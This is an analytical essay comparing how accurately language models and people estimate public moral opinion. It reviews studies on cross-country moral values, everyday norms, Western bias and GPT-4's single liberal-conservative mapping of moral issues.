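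None of this strictly measures calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it is 80% sure of are true, but a score from 1 to 7 doesn't correspond to a probability. Asking for a percentage might not help much. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a score from 0 to 100 mostly give a few round numbers, which makes estimates of their calibration unreliable.

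It may be more useful to ask a model how much people disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of Americans' ratings correlated at 0.53 with the real figures, and its estimates of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81. A user could at least learn from such estimates that a claim about "most people" concerns a disputed question.

Researchers can also predict a model's errors without asking the model. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this for GPT-4o mini, using only the wording of the question, the demographic group and the type of prompt. On questions outside its training data, the statistical model explained 27% of the variation in the error of the average and 53% of the variation in Wasserstein distance. But training such a model requires survey results for many similar questions, which researchers don't have for many countries.

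## Do models judge public moral opinion better than people do?

Suppose a model estimates that 39% of Americans call gambling morally wrong. That is 10 points above the result of Pew Research Center's survey, which has a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the survey is the better source for anyone willing to look it up. But most people rely on their impression of what others think. If that impression is usually off by 15 points, a model that is off by 10 is an improvement.

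### How wrong people are about one another

In late 2016, the polling company Ipsos asked people to guess what percentage of their country had told pollsters that homosexuality, sex between unmarried adults and abortion were morally unacceptable. Its *Perils of Perception* (2016) compares the average guesses in 35 countries and territories with the survey results, which came mostly from Pew. The table gives both percentages for six countries and the average for all 35.

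| Country | Homosexuality: guess | Homosexuality: survey | Unmarried sex: guess | Unmarried sex: survey | Abortion: guess | Abortion: survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 36 | 5 | 34 | 5 | 37 | 8 |
| Britain | 28 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 34 | 25 |
| United States | 42 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 48 | 49 |
| Brazil | 51 | 39 | 43 | 35 | 61 | 79 |
| Turkey | 76 | 78 | 72 | 91 | 62 | 52 |
| Indonesia | 79 | 93 | 79 | 97 | 78 | 89 |
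| All 35 | 49 | 37 | 35 | 30 | 47 | 41 |

The guesses were off by an average of 15 points in either direction on homosexuality, 12 on unmarried sex and 13 on abortion. In 27 of the 35 places, people overestimated how many of their compatriots condemned homosexuality. In 12 of the 105 comparisons, the average guess was on the wrong side of 50%. For example, Mexicans guessed that 59% of their country condemned homosexuality when the survey found 40%, and Chileans guessed that 46% condemned abortion when it found 64%.

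A single person's guess would usually be even further off, because high and low guesses partly cancel out in an average. But some of the error may come from who was guessing. In Ipsos' *Perceptions are not reality* (2016), Bobby Duffy suggests that online respondents in countries with low internet use overestimate how much the rest of the country resembles them. That could explain why Indonesians' guesses were too low.

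Americans are much harder for a model to beat, because their average guesses were off by only 5, 3 and 1 points. A model with a 10-point error would do worse than the Americans' average guess but far better than the Dutch one.

People misjudge others on many subjects besides morality. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people, on topics from political opinions to incomes. Even when answers within half a standard deviation of the truth counted as correct, a majority was correct on only a fifth of the beliefs.

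The errors also tended to go in one direction. For almost half the beliefs, more than 2.5 times as many people erred in one direction as in the other. People judged their own group more accurately than rival groups, and they tended to think members of their own group shared their views, which resembles the false consensus effect discussed later.

These results may exaggerate how often people are wrong, since researchers are more likely to publish evidence of a misperception than of an accurate belief. Researchers also measure the "true" opinion only by what people tell pollsters. Bursztyn and Yang point out that when an opinion carries a stigma, what people say about others may be more accurate than what they say about themselves.

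### GPT-4.5 against 555 Americans

The most striking result in the models' favor comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

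Each participant's score was the average distance between their own ratings and the group's average ratings. The researchers scored the models the same way, but asked them to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. They also allowed the models to use decimals and averaged five answers per scenario. The table shows the results, including those with the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings.

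| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The models' errors are small, but the comparison with people is unfair because nobody asked the participants to guess what others would say. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the standard error of the average was typically 0.32. Individual ratings therefore had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). The rating of someone with an ordinary opinion would usually be about 1.6 points from the average, even if they knew the average exactly.

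Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared norm, not stating a personal preference. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but would be much less so for abortion, since someone who calls abortion wrong usually knows that many people disagree.

Social appropriateness also differs from moral wrongness. Singing in class is inappropriate, but few people would call it immoral. Appropriateness also depends more on the setting. The same song is fine in a park, whereas the place where someone fills in a tax form doesn't affect whether cheating on it is wrong. Religion and politics strongly influence opinion on abortion and homosexuality, but probably matter less for whistling in an elevator. A model could therefore know a lot about American manners and still misjudge how Americans divide on a moral question.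 *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that models' knowledge of manners doesn't carry over well to other countries either.

The models often made the same mistakes. All four overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there, by 2 to 3 points. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, perhaps because they did not account for people reading hymns and prayers there.

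Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of that correlation may exist only because the models were all compared with the same imperfect human averages. But the standard error of those averages, 0.32, would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

### When people have to guess too

A fairer comparison asks people and models the same question. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) did this in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, with 4,407 statements, 2,046 people and 35 models. The statements ranged from plain facts to sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For each statement, the person or model indicated whether they agreed and whether most other people would.

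On this test, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third.

This isn't a clean test of reporting opinion either, because half of the score depends on whether the model itself agrees with the majority. A model that correctly predicted every majority but often disagreed with it would get a low score. The researchers also took the models' answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which often makes models look worse than asking them directly. With only about 23 people rating each statement, chance sometimes determined the majority. For example, 12 people agreed with the saying about success and nine disagreed.

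The comparison by Meister and colleagues described earlier comes closer to answering this question, because people and GPT-4 both estimated percentages. GPT-4's error was about 18% smaller than people's, which is a real advantage but a much weaker result than beating every participant. The questions weren't specifically about moral views, so the result doesn't show that models would beat people on the questions Ipsos asked.

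### Predicting what people think others think

Ipsos's respondents were often wrong about their compatriots, and a model could try to predict their wrong answers. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested whether models can make this kind of prediction in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, using a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but people guessed that only 43% of others would.

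The researchers asked four models to predict the average guess in each country. In one version of the test, the models received only the country's name. In another, they also received the share of people who were actually willing to contribute. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Country name only | With actual willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
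| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Having the true figure made Claude and Llama more accurate at estimating people's guesses but made GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate. Those two placed the guesses too close to actual willingness, overestimating how well informed people are.

Claude and Llama's result is good but not remarkable. On average, people underestimated willingness in their country by 28.7 points. Judging by how much that gap varied across countries, subtracting 28.7 points from each country's actual willingness would have given an average error of about 7 points. An ordinary regression did about as well as Claude.

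This is a different task from reporting opinion, and in some ways the opposite one. The correct worldwide answer is 43% for what people think others would do and 69% for what they say they would do themselves, so a model that confused the two would be off by 26 points. Models could easily make this mistake because training text contains both people's own opinions and their mistaken claims about public opinion. Powdthavee and Geiger's experiment can't show whether models make it, because they never had to estimate actual willingness.

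A model that could estimate both what people believe and what they think others believe would be more useful than one that could do only one of these. It could tell a Dutch user that few people in the Netherlands condemn homosexuality and that most people overestimate the number. The Ipsos questions would be a good way to test whether a model can do both for moral opinion.

### Is beating individuals good enough?

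A common worry about models is that a popular one can give millions of people the same wrong figure. But people who guess for themselves often err in the same direction too, so their mistakes don't cancel out. The average Dutch guess, for example, was about 30 points above the survey results on all three questions.

Whether a model improves its users' beliefs about public opinion depends on how accurate those beliefs already are. Going by the survey figures in the table, a model that overstated disapproval by 10 points everywhere would estimate that 15% of Dutch people condemn homosexuality. The true share is 5%, but Dutch people guessed 36%, so the model would make their beliefs more accurate. The same model would estimate that 59% of Americans condemn abortion. The survey found 49% and Americans guessed 48%, so the model would wrongly convince them that a majority condemns it.

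People would probably believe the model to some extent. Bursztyn and Yang found that accurate information moved people's beliefs at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of the studies that measured this change. Inaccurate figures from a trusted source might be just as persuasive. Effects on behavior are less certain, because large changes appeared mostly in studies that measured behavior right after people received the information.

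Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because the two models' errors can be correlated. On the everyday scenarios, the correlation between GPT-4.5's and Gemini's errors was 0.6. If two models' errors are equally large and have that correlation, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by about 11%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent.

So I wouldn't count beating the typical individual as good enough for a model that millions of people consult.

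A better standard is whether the model's estimate is more accurate than the population's average guess on the particular question, because that shows whether consulting the model would make people's shared picture of one another's moral views more accurate. Where a good survey exists, the model should match it, since the model could look up the result.

Unlike a misperception shared across a country, an error shared by a model's users can be corrected for all of them at once by the developer. But the developer first has to find the error, which requires a survey. On questions that pollsters haven't asked, users who got the same wrong figure from the same model may compare answers and take their agreement as confirmation.

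## Which countries' moral views do models misreport?

Most researchers who compare countries find that language models estimate moral opinion most accurately for Western countries. In *EvalMORAAL*, for example, the correlation between models' estimates and survey answers was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. Models were also more accurate for Western countries in two 2026 studies that each covered dozens of countries, but in the second, most of the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences between the countries.

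### Six moral values in 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, had models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on moral values. The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into a few basic kinds. This version covers care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. One purity statement is that the human body should be treated like a temple, according to the researchers' summary in La Nación, *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales*.

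In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Dolan (2026) reports that 90,802 people rated each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then put the same statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ten times each, and collected 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

To measure the total error for a country, they used the Euclidean distance between the model's six scores and the respondents' six scores:

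*D* = √Σ (*mᵥ* − *hᵥ*)²

Here *mᵥ* is the model's estimate for value *v*, *hᵥ* is the human average, and the sum runs over the six values. A model that missed every value by half a point would have a distance of about 1.2.

The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones.

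GPT-4o's estimates of overall moral concern were more accurate for Western nations than for non-Western ones, according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026). The model overestimated Western moral concern, but its errors were smaller than for other nations.

An earlier preprint of the study reports a sample of 93,198 people in the same 48 countries. That is about 2,400 fewer people, too small a difference to matter much, and the preprint reports the same pattern of errors. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same researchers, also uses the smaller figure and singles out the Middle East as the region with especially poor estimates.

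The researchers checked whether language explained the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The researchers also tested the models with a different theory, morality as cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family and returning favors. Compared with data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models' estimates for non-Western populations were again far off.

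The main survey ran online, so its respondents may be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for that. If the Moroccans who responded care less about purity than other Moroccans do, the models underestimated Morocco's concern for purity by even more than the study shows.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The researchers queried them in 2024 and say in La Nación that they don't know whether newer models make the same errors. Accounts also differ on whether the models were asked to estimate the average person's answers, as Dolan describes, or to answer as an "average citizen", as the La Nación summary describes. The second is closer to emulation, which usually gives worse results than estimation.

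### Stereotype or lack of information?

Zewail and colleagues interpret the errors as moral stereotyping. People often see more good qualities in their own group than in outsiders, and the researchers expected models trained mostly on Western text to do the same for Western countries.

But a model with no such preference could make errors in the same directions. Suppose people's average moral concern is 3.2 in a Western country and 4.0 in a non-Western one. A model that couldn't distinguish the two countries might estimate 3.6 for both, which would be too high for the Western country and too low for the other.

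Stereotyping and too little variation can be distinguished by looking at a model's estimates rather than its errors. If a model gave Australians higher scores than Moroccans when the survey found the opposite, that would be evidence of a stereotype. Too little variation would show up as scores that were in the right order but too close together. Münker (2025) raises a similar possibility in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*. He compared models with people in 19 cultural contexts, using a moral foundations questionnaire, and asked whether the models represent human values or merely average across them.

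Some of the error could also come from how people use rating scales. In a country where people readily agree with almost any statement, respondents would score high on all six values, and this would be counted as greater moral concern. A model could estimate their beliefs accurately and still give numbers lower than their survey scores. A question with opposed options, such as whether divorce is acceptable or wrong, would avoid the problem.

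### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A study by Eriksson and colleagues from September 2026 covers newer models and more societies. They asked about manners, such as arguing at a party, rather than moral values. They combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, and used ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies of how appropriate each was, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They told each model to estimate the average rating among respondents from a named society.

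The first two columns of the table show how accurately models report differences between societies on the same scenario, and the last column shows how accurately they report differences between scenarios in the same society.

| Model | Spread between societies (real spread = 1) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
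| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at estimating which behaviors people in a given society consider more appropriate than others. They were poor at estimating which societies are stricter about a given behavior, and they understated the differences between societies by more than half. Correcting for sampling noise raised the estimated differences to about half their real size and the correlations between estimated and actual strictness to between 0.26 and 0.40.

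Within a society, the models' ratings of the different scenarios were 33% to 58% more spread out than people's ratings, so the models weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers.

The small spread between societies sounds like the main fault, but the weak correlation is worse. Let *c* be the model's spread divided by the real spread, and *r* the correlation across societies. Leaving aside any error in a scenario's overall level, the squared-error formula applied earlier to GPT-4.1's family-values estimates becomes, as a multiple of the real variance between societies,

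1 + *c*² − 2*rc*

A model that gave all 90 societies the same rating would have *c* = 0 and an error of 1. Putting the averages from the table into the formula gives errors of 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.98 for both GPT models and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because they use averages over 150 scenarios, but they suggest that the models' estimates were little or no better than if they had ignored the society's name.

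The formula also shows that spreading the estimates further apart would not help. The error is smallest when *c* equals *r*, so GPT-5, with a correlation of 0.27, would have been most accurate if its estimates had varied even less than they did. If they varied as much as the real ratings but had the same correlation, the error would rise to 1.46. Larger differences would make the models more accurate only if they had better information about which societies are stricter, or prompts that drew it out.

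Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was similar for the other models. All the models did better on behaviors that respondents tended to call vulgar, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on these.

Vulgarity is related to purity, the value that Zewail and colleagues' models underestimated. The two results are compatible because a model can correctly rank Indonesia above Canada in concern for purity while underestimating that concern in both countries.

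The human data have weaknesses here too, since 70% of a society's respondents were students on average and none of the samples were nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general raised its correlation with student ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples also reproduced known differences between countries on other questions. For example, their averages for belief in God correlated at 0.85 with those from representative surveys.

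### Are estimates really better for rich countries?

Eriksson and colleagues' results seem to confirm that models do better on rich countries. After the researchers removed each society's overall difference in level, the models' errors were smaller in societies with a higher Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (correlations from −0.52 to −0.77).

Most of this relationship disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's ratings were compared with other societies' and how widely they varied between scenarios. More developed societies tended to have typical ratings that varied a lot, and models that exaggerate the differences between scenarios match such ratings better. The adjustment isn't conclusive because development and variation are too closely correlated (0.71) for a statistical model to separate their effects cleanly.

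By a different measure, the model's estimates are no better for the West, which here includes all of Europe, than for other societies. For each scenario, the researchers calculated how far a society's rating was from the average of all societies, then measured how much of that difference appeared in the model's estimates. A score of 1 would mean the estimates fully reproduced these differences, and 0 would mean they didn't reflect them at all.

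| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

All four models did best on Asia, but even there they captured less than half of what makes societies distinctive. So a model can give more accurate ratings for Denmark than for Nigeria without capturing more of what makes Denmark distinctive.

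That weakens the argument that models must have learned more about Western norms than about others. Whatever the reason, someone who asks about Nigeria still gets a less accurate answer than someone who asks about a Western country.

### Whose norms are the default?

Many users ask what "people" think without naming a country. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also had the models rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society in the prompt, and compared these ratings with the models' estimates for each of the 90 societies. The closest match was the United States for three models. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, with the United States a very close second.

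The default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey results matched these ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default ratings resemble the models' descriptions of Americans, which are partly wrong. The models weren't asked what anyone else thinks when they gave the default ratings, so these are closer to the models' own answers than to reports of other people's views. But if a model's unqualified claims about "most people" draw on the same default, an Indonesian reader could get an inaccurate description of Americans and take it for a description of Indonesians.

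### Asking in the local language

A model asked in Indonesian might plausibly draw on text by Indonesians and reflect their views. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this idea on GPT-4o mini. They asked it 13 questions from both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, on topics from tax cheating to abortion, in the languages that interviewers had used. The model answered each question ten times per language, on the surveys' usual 10-point scale. For countries with several survey languages, the researchers weighted each language's results by its share of the interviews. Nigeria's score, for instance, gave English a weight of 55%, Hausa 28%, Yoruba 14% and Igbo 3%.

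In this experiment, the researchers asked the model for its own views and never mentioned a country. They say the comparison does not assess how accurately the model represents a population.

The model's answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also showed a smaller gap between Western and non-Western countries than the surveys do, mostly because of the questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar offenses almost completely in every language. Its answers on political violence varied more than public opinion does.

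Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the model was stricter or more permissive than non-Western publics about issues such as homosexuality. They write in their results that it was stricter, but also that its answers clustered around Western levels of acceptance, which are higher. Only the second statement fits their explanation of why Western and non-Western countries moved closer together, so the model was probably more permissive.

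The design also limits how well the model could have done. Twelve of the countries and territories, including Mexico and Argentina, used only Spanish in the survey, so they received the same score. Seven Arab countries shared another score. No model could have reproduced the differences within these groups without information about which country was meant.

Eriksson and colleagues avoided this problem by both naming the society and changing the language. In 16 societies, prompts in the local language reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points and raised the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also became more varied, but some of the added variation had little to do with the societies. In a smaller test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the spread of GPT-5.4's estimates was 0.36 times the real spread when all the prompts were in English and 0.75 times when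 each country's prompts were in its own language. When the prompts for all four countries were in the same non-English language, the spread was on average no larger than in English, so the extra variation came mainly from mixing languages.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clear comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic.

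### Why would models know less about some societies?

The most common explanation is that models see too little text from non-Western societies. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, and Arabic makes up less than 1% of large training datasets, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026). Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. That would fit this explanation, since people in those countries can publish more of what they think. But these countries are also rich and Western, so press freedom may not be the reason for the accuracy.

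The share of training text in a language is a poor measure of how much text a society that uses it contributes. Nigeria is one of the countries where models underestimated moral concern, yet more than half of its World Values Survey interviews were in English, the language that models have seen most. If the problem there is a lack of text, the models must lack text written by Nigerians, not text in English.

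Models may also learn about some societies mainly from foreigners' descriptions. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes more than 20 million queries asking ChatGPT to compare places. When asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT put almost all low-income countries at the bottom, especially those in Africa. The researchers attribute such rankings partly to uneven coverage and to tropes in the training text. A model that absorbed those tropes might also portray Nigerians as less morally concerned than they are. However, a familiar Western stereotype portrays Muslim societies as very traditional, which would lead a model to overestimate Moroccans' concern for purity. The models tended to underestimate concern for purity, particularly outside the West, so if they repeat foreigners' stereotypes, they don't repeat all of them.

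Post-training is another possible cause. Atari suggests that the errors partly reflect how developers adapt models for use as chatbots, which often involves Western raters. A Russian study described in Profile's *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (2026) found that models acquire cultural values especially during post-training, and that two models post-trained in Russia reproduce the Russian context more accurately. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation by Chinese and American models, cites research in which models' values depended more on how developers had aligned them than on the developers' nationality. Both findings concern the values that models express, which may not affect their estimates of what other people believe.

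Post-training can't be the only cause, because Ramezani and Xu found a similar Western advantage in much older models that had little or no training on human ratings.

A model may also have the information but be unlikely to use it when given an ordinary prompt. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a test covering 107 countries, in which naming the culture reduced bias for 71% to 81% of the countries. For those countries, the models evidently had some relevant information that they didn't use by default. For the rest, the information could be missing, or the prompt could have failed to bring it out. Eriksson and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these possibilities from their own results.

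### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The lack of non-Western training text is a plausible but untested explanation, according to the 48-country study. One way to test it would be to train a model further on text written by Moroccans, leaving out any survey results, and ask it again about Morocco and Algeria. If a lack of local text is the problem, the estimates for Morocco should improve more than those for Algeria.

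Researchers could test whether models repeat outsiders' descriptions by asking Americans to guess how Moroccans and Nigerians would answer the questionnaire. If a model learned about these countries from outsiders, it should make many of the same mistakes as the Americans. It should also do worse on countries written about mostly by foreigners than on countries written about mostly by local people.

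To test whether post-training causes the errors, researchers could compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same countries and questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues made such comparisons only for American opinion. If the base model's errors outside the West were just as large, post-training would not be the cause. If they were smaller, researchers could post-train copies of the base model with raters from different countries to see whether the effect depends on the raters' nationality or occurs with any post-training.

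## Which moral issues do models misjudge?

In one test, the accuracy of GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion differed more between issues than between rich and poor countries. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson, 2024) found that the model's estimates showed very well which countries accept homosexuality, but were useless for showing which are more tolerant of fare-dodging.

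In October 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4 how justifiable people in each of 63 countries consider 18 acts, on the 1-to-10 scale of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Before comparing the estimates with the survey averages, they standardized both sets of figures for each issue:

*z* = (country's score − average score of all countries) ÷ standard deviation

GPT-4 therefore got no credit for ranking the acts, only for telling countries apart.

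The overall correlation was 0.47. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues did not standardize the issues, and GPT-4 reached 0.85. The prompts and countries also differed, but much of the gap is probably because ranking the acts correctly raises the correlation in *EvalMORAAL*. For single issues, the correlations averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.90 for homosexuality to 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport.

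### Two lines in the survey, one in GPT-4's estimates

To see why accuracy varied so much, Strimling and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds how few numbers are needed to describe a set of data. Suppose the countries that accept divorce also accept abortion and casual sex. A single position on a line from strict to permissive then describes a country's views on all three fairly well. Factor analysis looks for such lines, called factors. With two of them, country *i*'s standardized score on issue *j* is roughly

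*z*ᵢⱼ ≈ *a*ⱼ*F*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*G*ᵢ

Here *F*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are the country's positions on the two lines. The numbers *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, called loadings, run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the issue follows each line. A negative loading means acceptance falls as a country moves up the line.

Two dimensions were needed to explain 78% of the variation in the survey data, but one explained the same share in GPT-4's estimates. The table gives the loadings for 11 of the 18 issues.

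| Issue | Survey: personal-sexual line | Survey: violent-dishonest line | GPT-4: single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.95 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Abortion | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Divorce | 0.91 | −0.12 | 0.97 |
| Suicide | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Accepting a bribe | 0.11 | 0.97 | −0.85 |
| Cheating on taxes | 0.18 | 0.88 | −0.81 |
| Avoiding a fare | 0.16 | 0.74 | −0.73 |
| Political violence | 0.24 | 0.94 | −0.78 |
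| A man beating his wife | −0.13 | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| Parents beating children | −0.32 | 0.51 | −0.95 |
| The death penalty | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.71 |

GPT-4's loadings are positive for sexual and personal matters and negative for violence and dishonesty. It therefore rates countries that are stricter about sex and divorce as more lenient about bribery, theft and wife-beating.

The loadings can also be used to estimate the correlation between any two issues. With uncorrelated lines, the correlation between issues *j* and *k* is about *a*ⱼ*a*ₖ + *b*ⱼ*b*ₖ. For divorce and bribery, that gives −0.82 in GPT-4's estimates (0.97 × −0.85) but −0.02 in the survey, where countries' views of the two issues are practically unrelated.

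Strimling and colleagues used a version of factor analysis that forces the two factors to be uncorrelated, so simple averages are a better test of whether they are independent. The researchers averaged each country's scores for the eight personal-sexual issues and for the ten violent-dishonest ones. The correlation between the two averages was −0.86 in GPT-4's estimates. In the survey it was 0.14, not significantly different from zero.

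The issues were grouped by the sign of GPT-4's loadings, so a strongly negative correlation in its estimates is unsurprising. But the survey's loadings produce almost the same groups. The exception is the death penalty, which fits neither group in the survey, although GPT-4's estimates associate it strongly with conservatism.

GPT-4 correctly estimates that countries that accept divorce tend to be less accepting of beating children, but it overstates the relationship. The actual correlation is about −0.35, going by the loadings, compared with −0.92 in GPT-4's estimates.

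### Are there really two lines?

Vauclair and Fischer (2011), in *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?*, had already divided the World Values Survey's moral questions into dishonest-illegal and personal-sexual issues. They found that a culture's emphasis on individual autonomy over group belonging predicted attitudes toward the personal-sexual issues, even after controlling for economic development, but not toward the dishonest-illegal ones.

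*Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* instead divides 15 of the survey's moral questions into three groups, with domestic violence separate from dishonesty. The number of lines needed depends partly on which questions researchers include and whether they compare people or countries, but either account requires more than one.

Individual answers don't show GPT-4's trade-off either. In the World Values Survey figures that Lam and colleagues published, the association is 0.45 between accepting fare-dodging and accepting tax-cheating, and 0.54 between accepting abortion and accepting divorce. Between fare-dodging and divorce it is only 0.16 but still positive, so people who accept divorce are, if anything, slightly more accepting of fare-dodging.

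A more serious problem is that the violent-dishonest line may not measure moral opinion at all. Few people anywhere call theft or wife-beating justifiable, so a country's average depends on the minority who choose a number above 1. Some of them may be answering carelessly or avoiding the ends of the scale. If these habits are more common in some countries, they would raise those countries' averages for bribery, theft and violence together, and GPT-4 would score badly for failing to predict how people fill in questionnaires. That could explain a correlation near zero, but not why GPT-4's estimates for these issues follow conservatism so closely.

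### A single rating of liberalism

Strimling and colleagues suspected that the single scale on which GPT-4 placed countries ran from liberal to conservative. They asked it to rate each country from 0 (conservative) to 100 (extremely liberal), then compared these ratings with the averages for both groups of issues.

| Correlation of GPT-4's liberalism rating with | Personal-sexual issues | Violent-dishonest issues |
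|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own estimates | 0.93 | −0.85 |
| The survey | 0.84 | −0.13 |

The single liberalism rating predicted a country's average strictness about sex and personal life in the survey almost as well as GPT-4's eight separate estimates did (0.84 against 0.85). For violence and dishonesty, GPT-4's average estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23. GPT-4 rated Armenia and the Philippines nearly the same, although they are the furthest apart of any two countries in the survey.

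The study doesn't show why GPT-4 rated conservative countries as tolerant of bribery. Its estimates may reflect how common an act is rather than how acceptable people find it. News reports about corruption in a country are weak evidence of whether its people approve, and those who have to pay bribes may resent them most. Researchers could check this by comparing the estimates with measures of corruption and violent crime.

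### The issue matters more than the country's income

Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 did better on rich countries. Strimling and colleagues later found the same for GPT-4, with an overall correlation of 0.50 for 42 richer countries and 0.16 for 21 poorer ones. They divided the groups at a national income of $4,255 per person, which put countries like Mexico in the richer group. The pattern changes when the results are also split by type of issue.

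| Countries | Personal-sexual issues | Violent-dishonest issues |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Poorer | 0.58 | −0.16 |

GPT-4 did much better on sexual and personal matters in poorer countries than on violence and dishonesty in richer ones. Income made a difference of 0.19 for personal-sexual issues and 0.46 for violent-dishonest ones, but the type of issue made a larger difference, 0.47 in richer countries and 0.74 in poorer ones. A study that asked only about sex and family life would therefore make GPT-4 look well informed about poor countries, and one that asked only about crime would make it look ignorant about rich ones.

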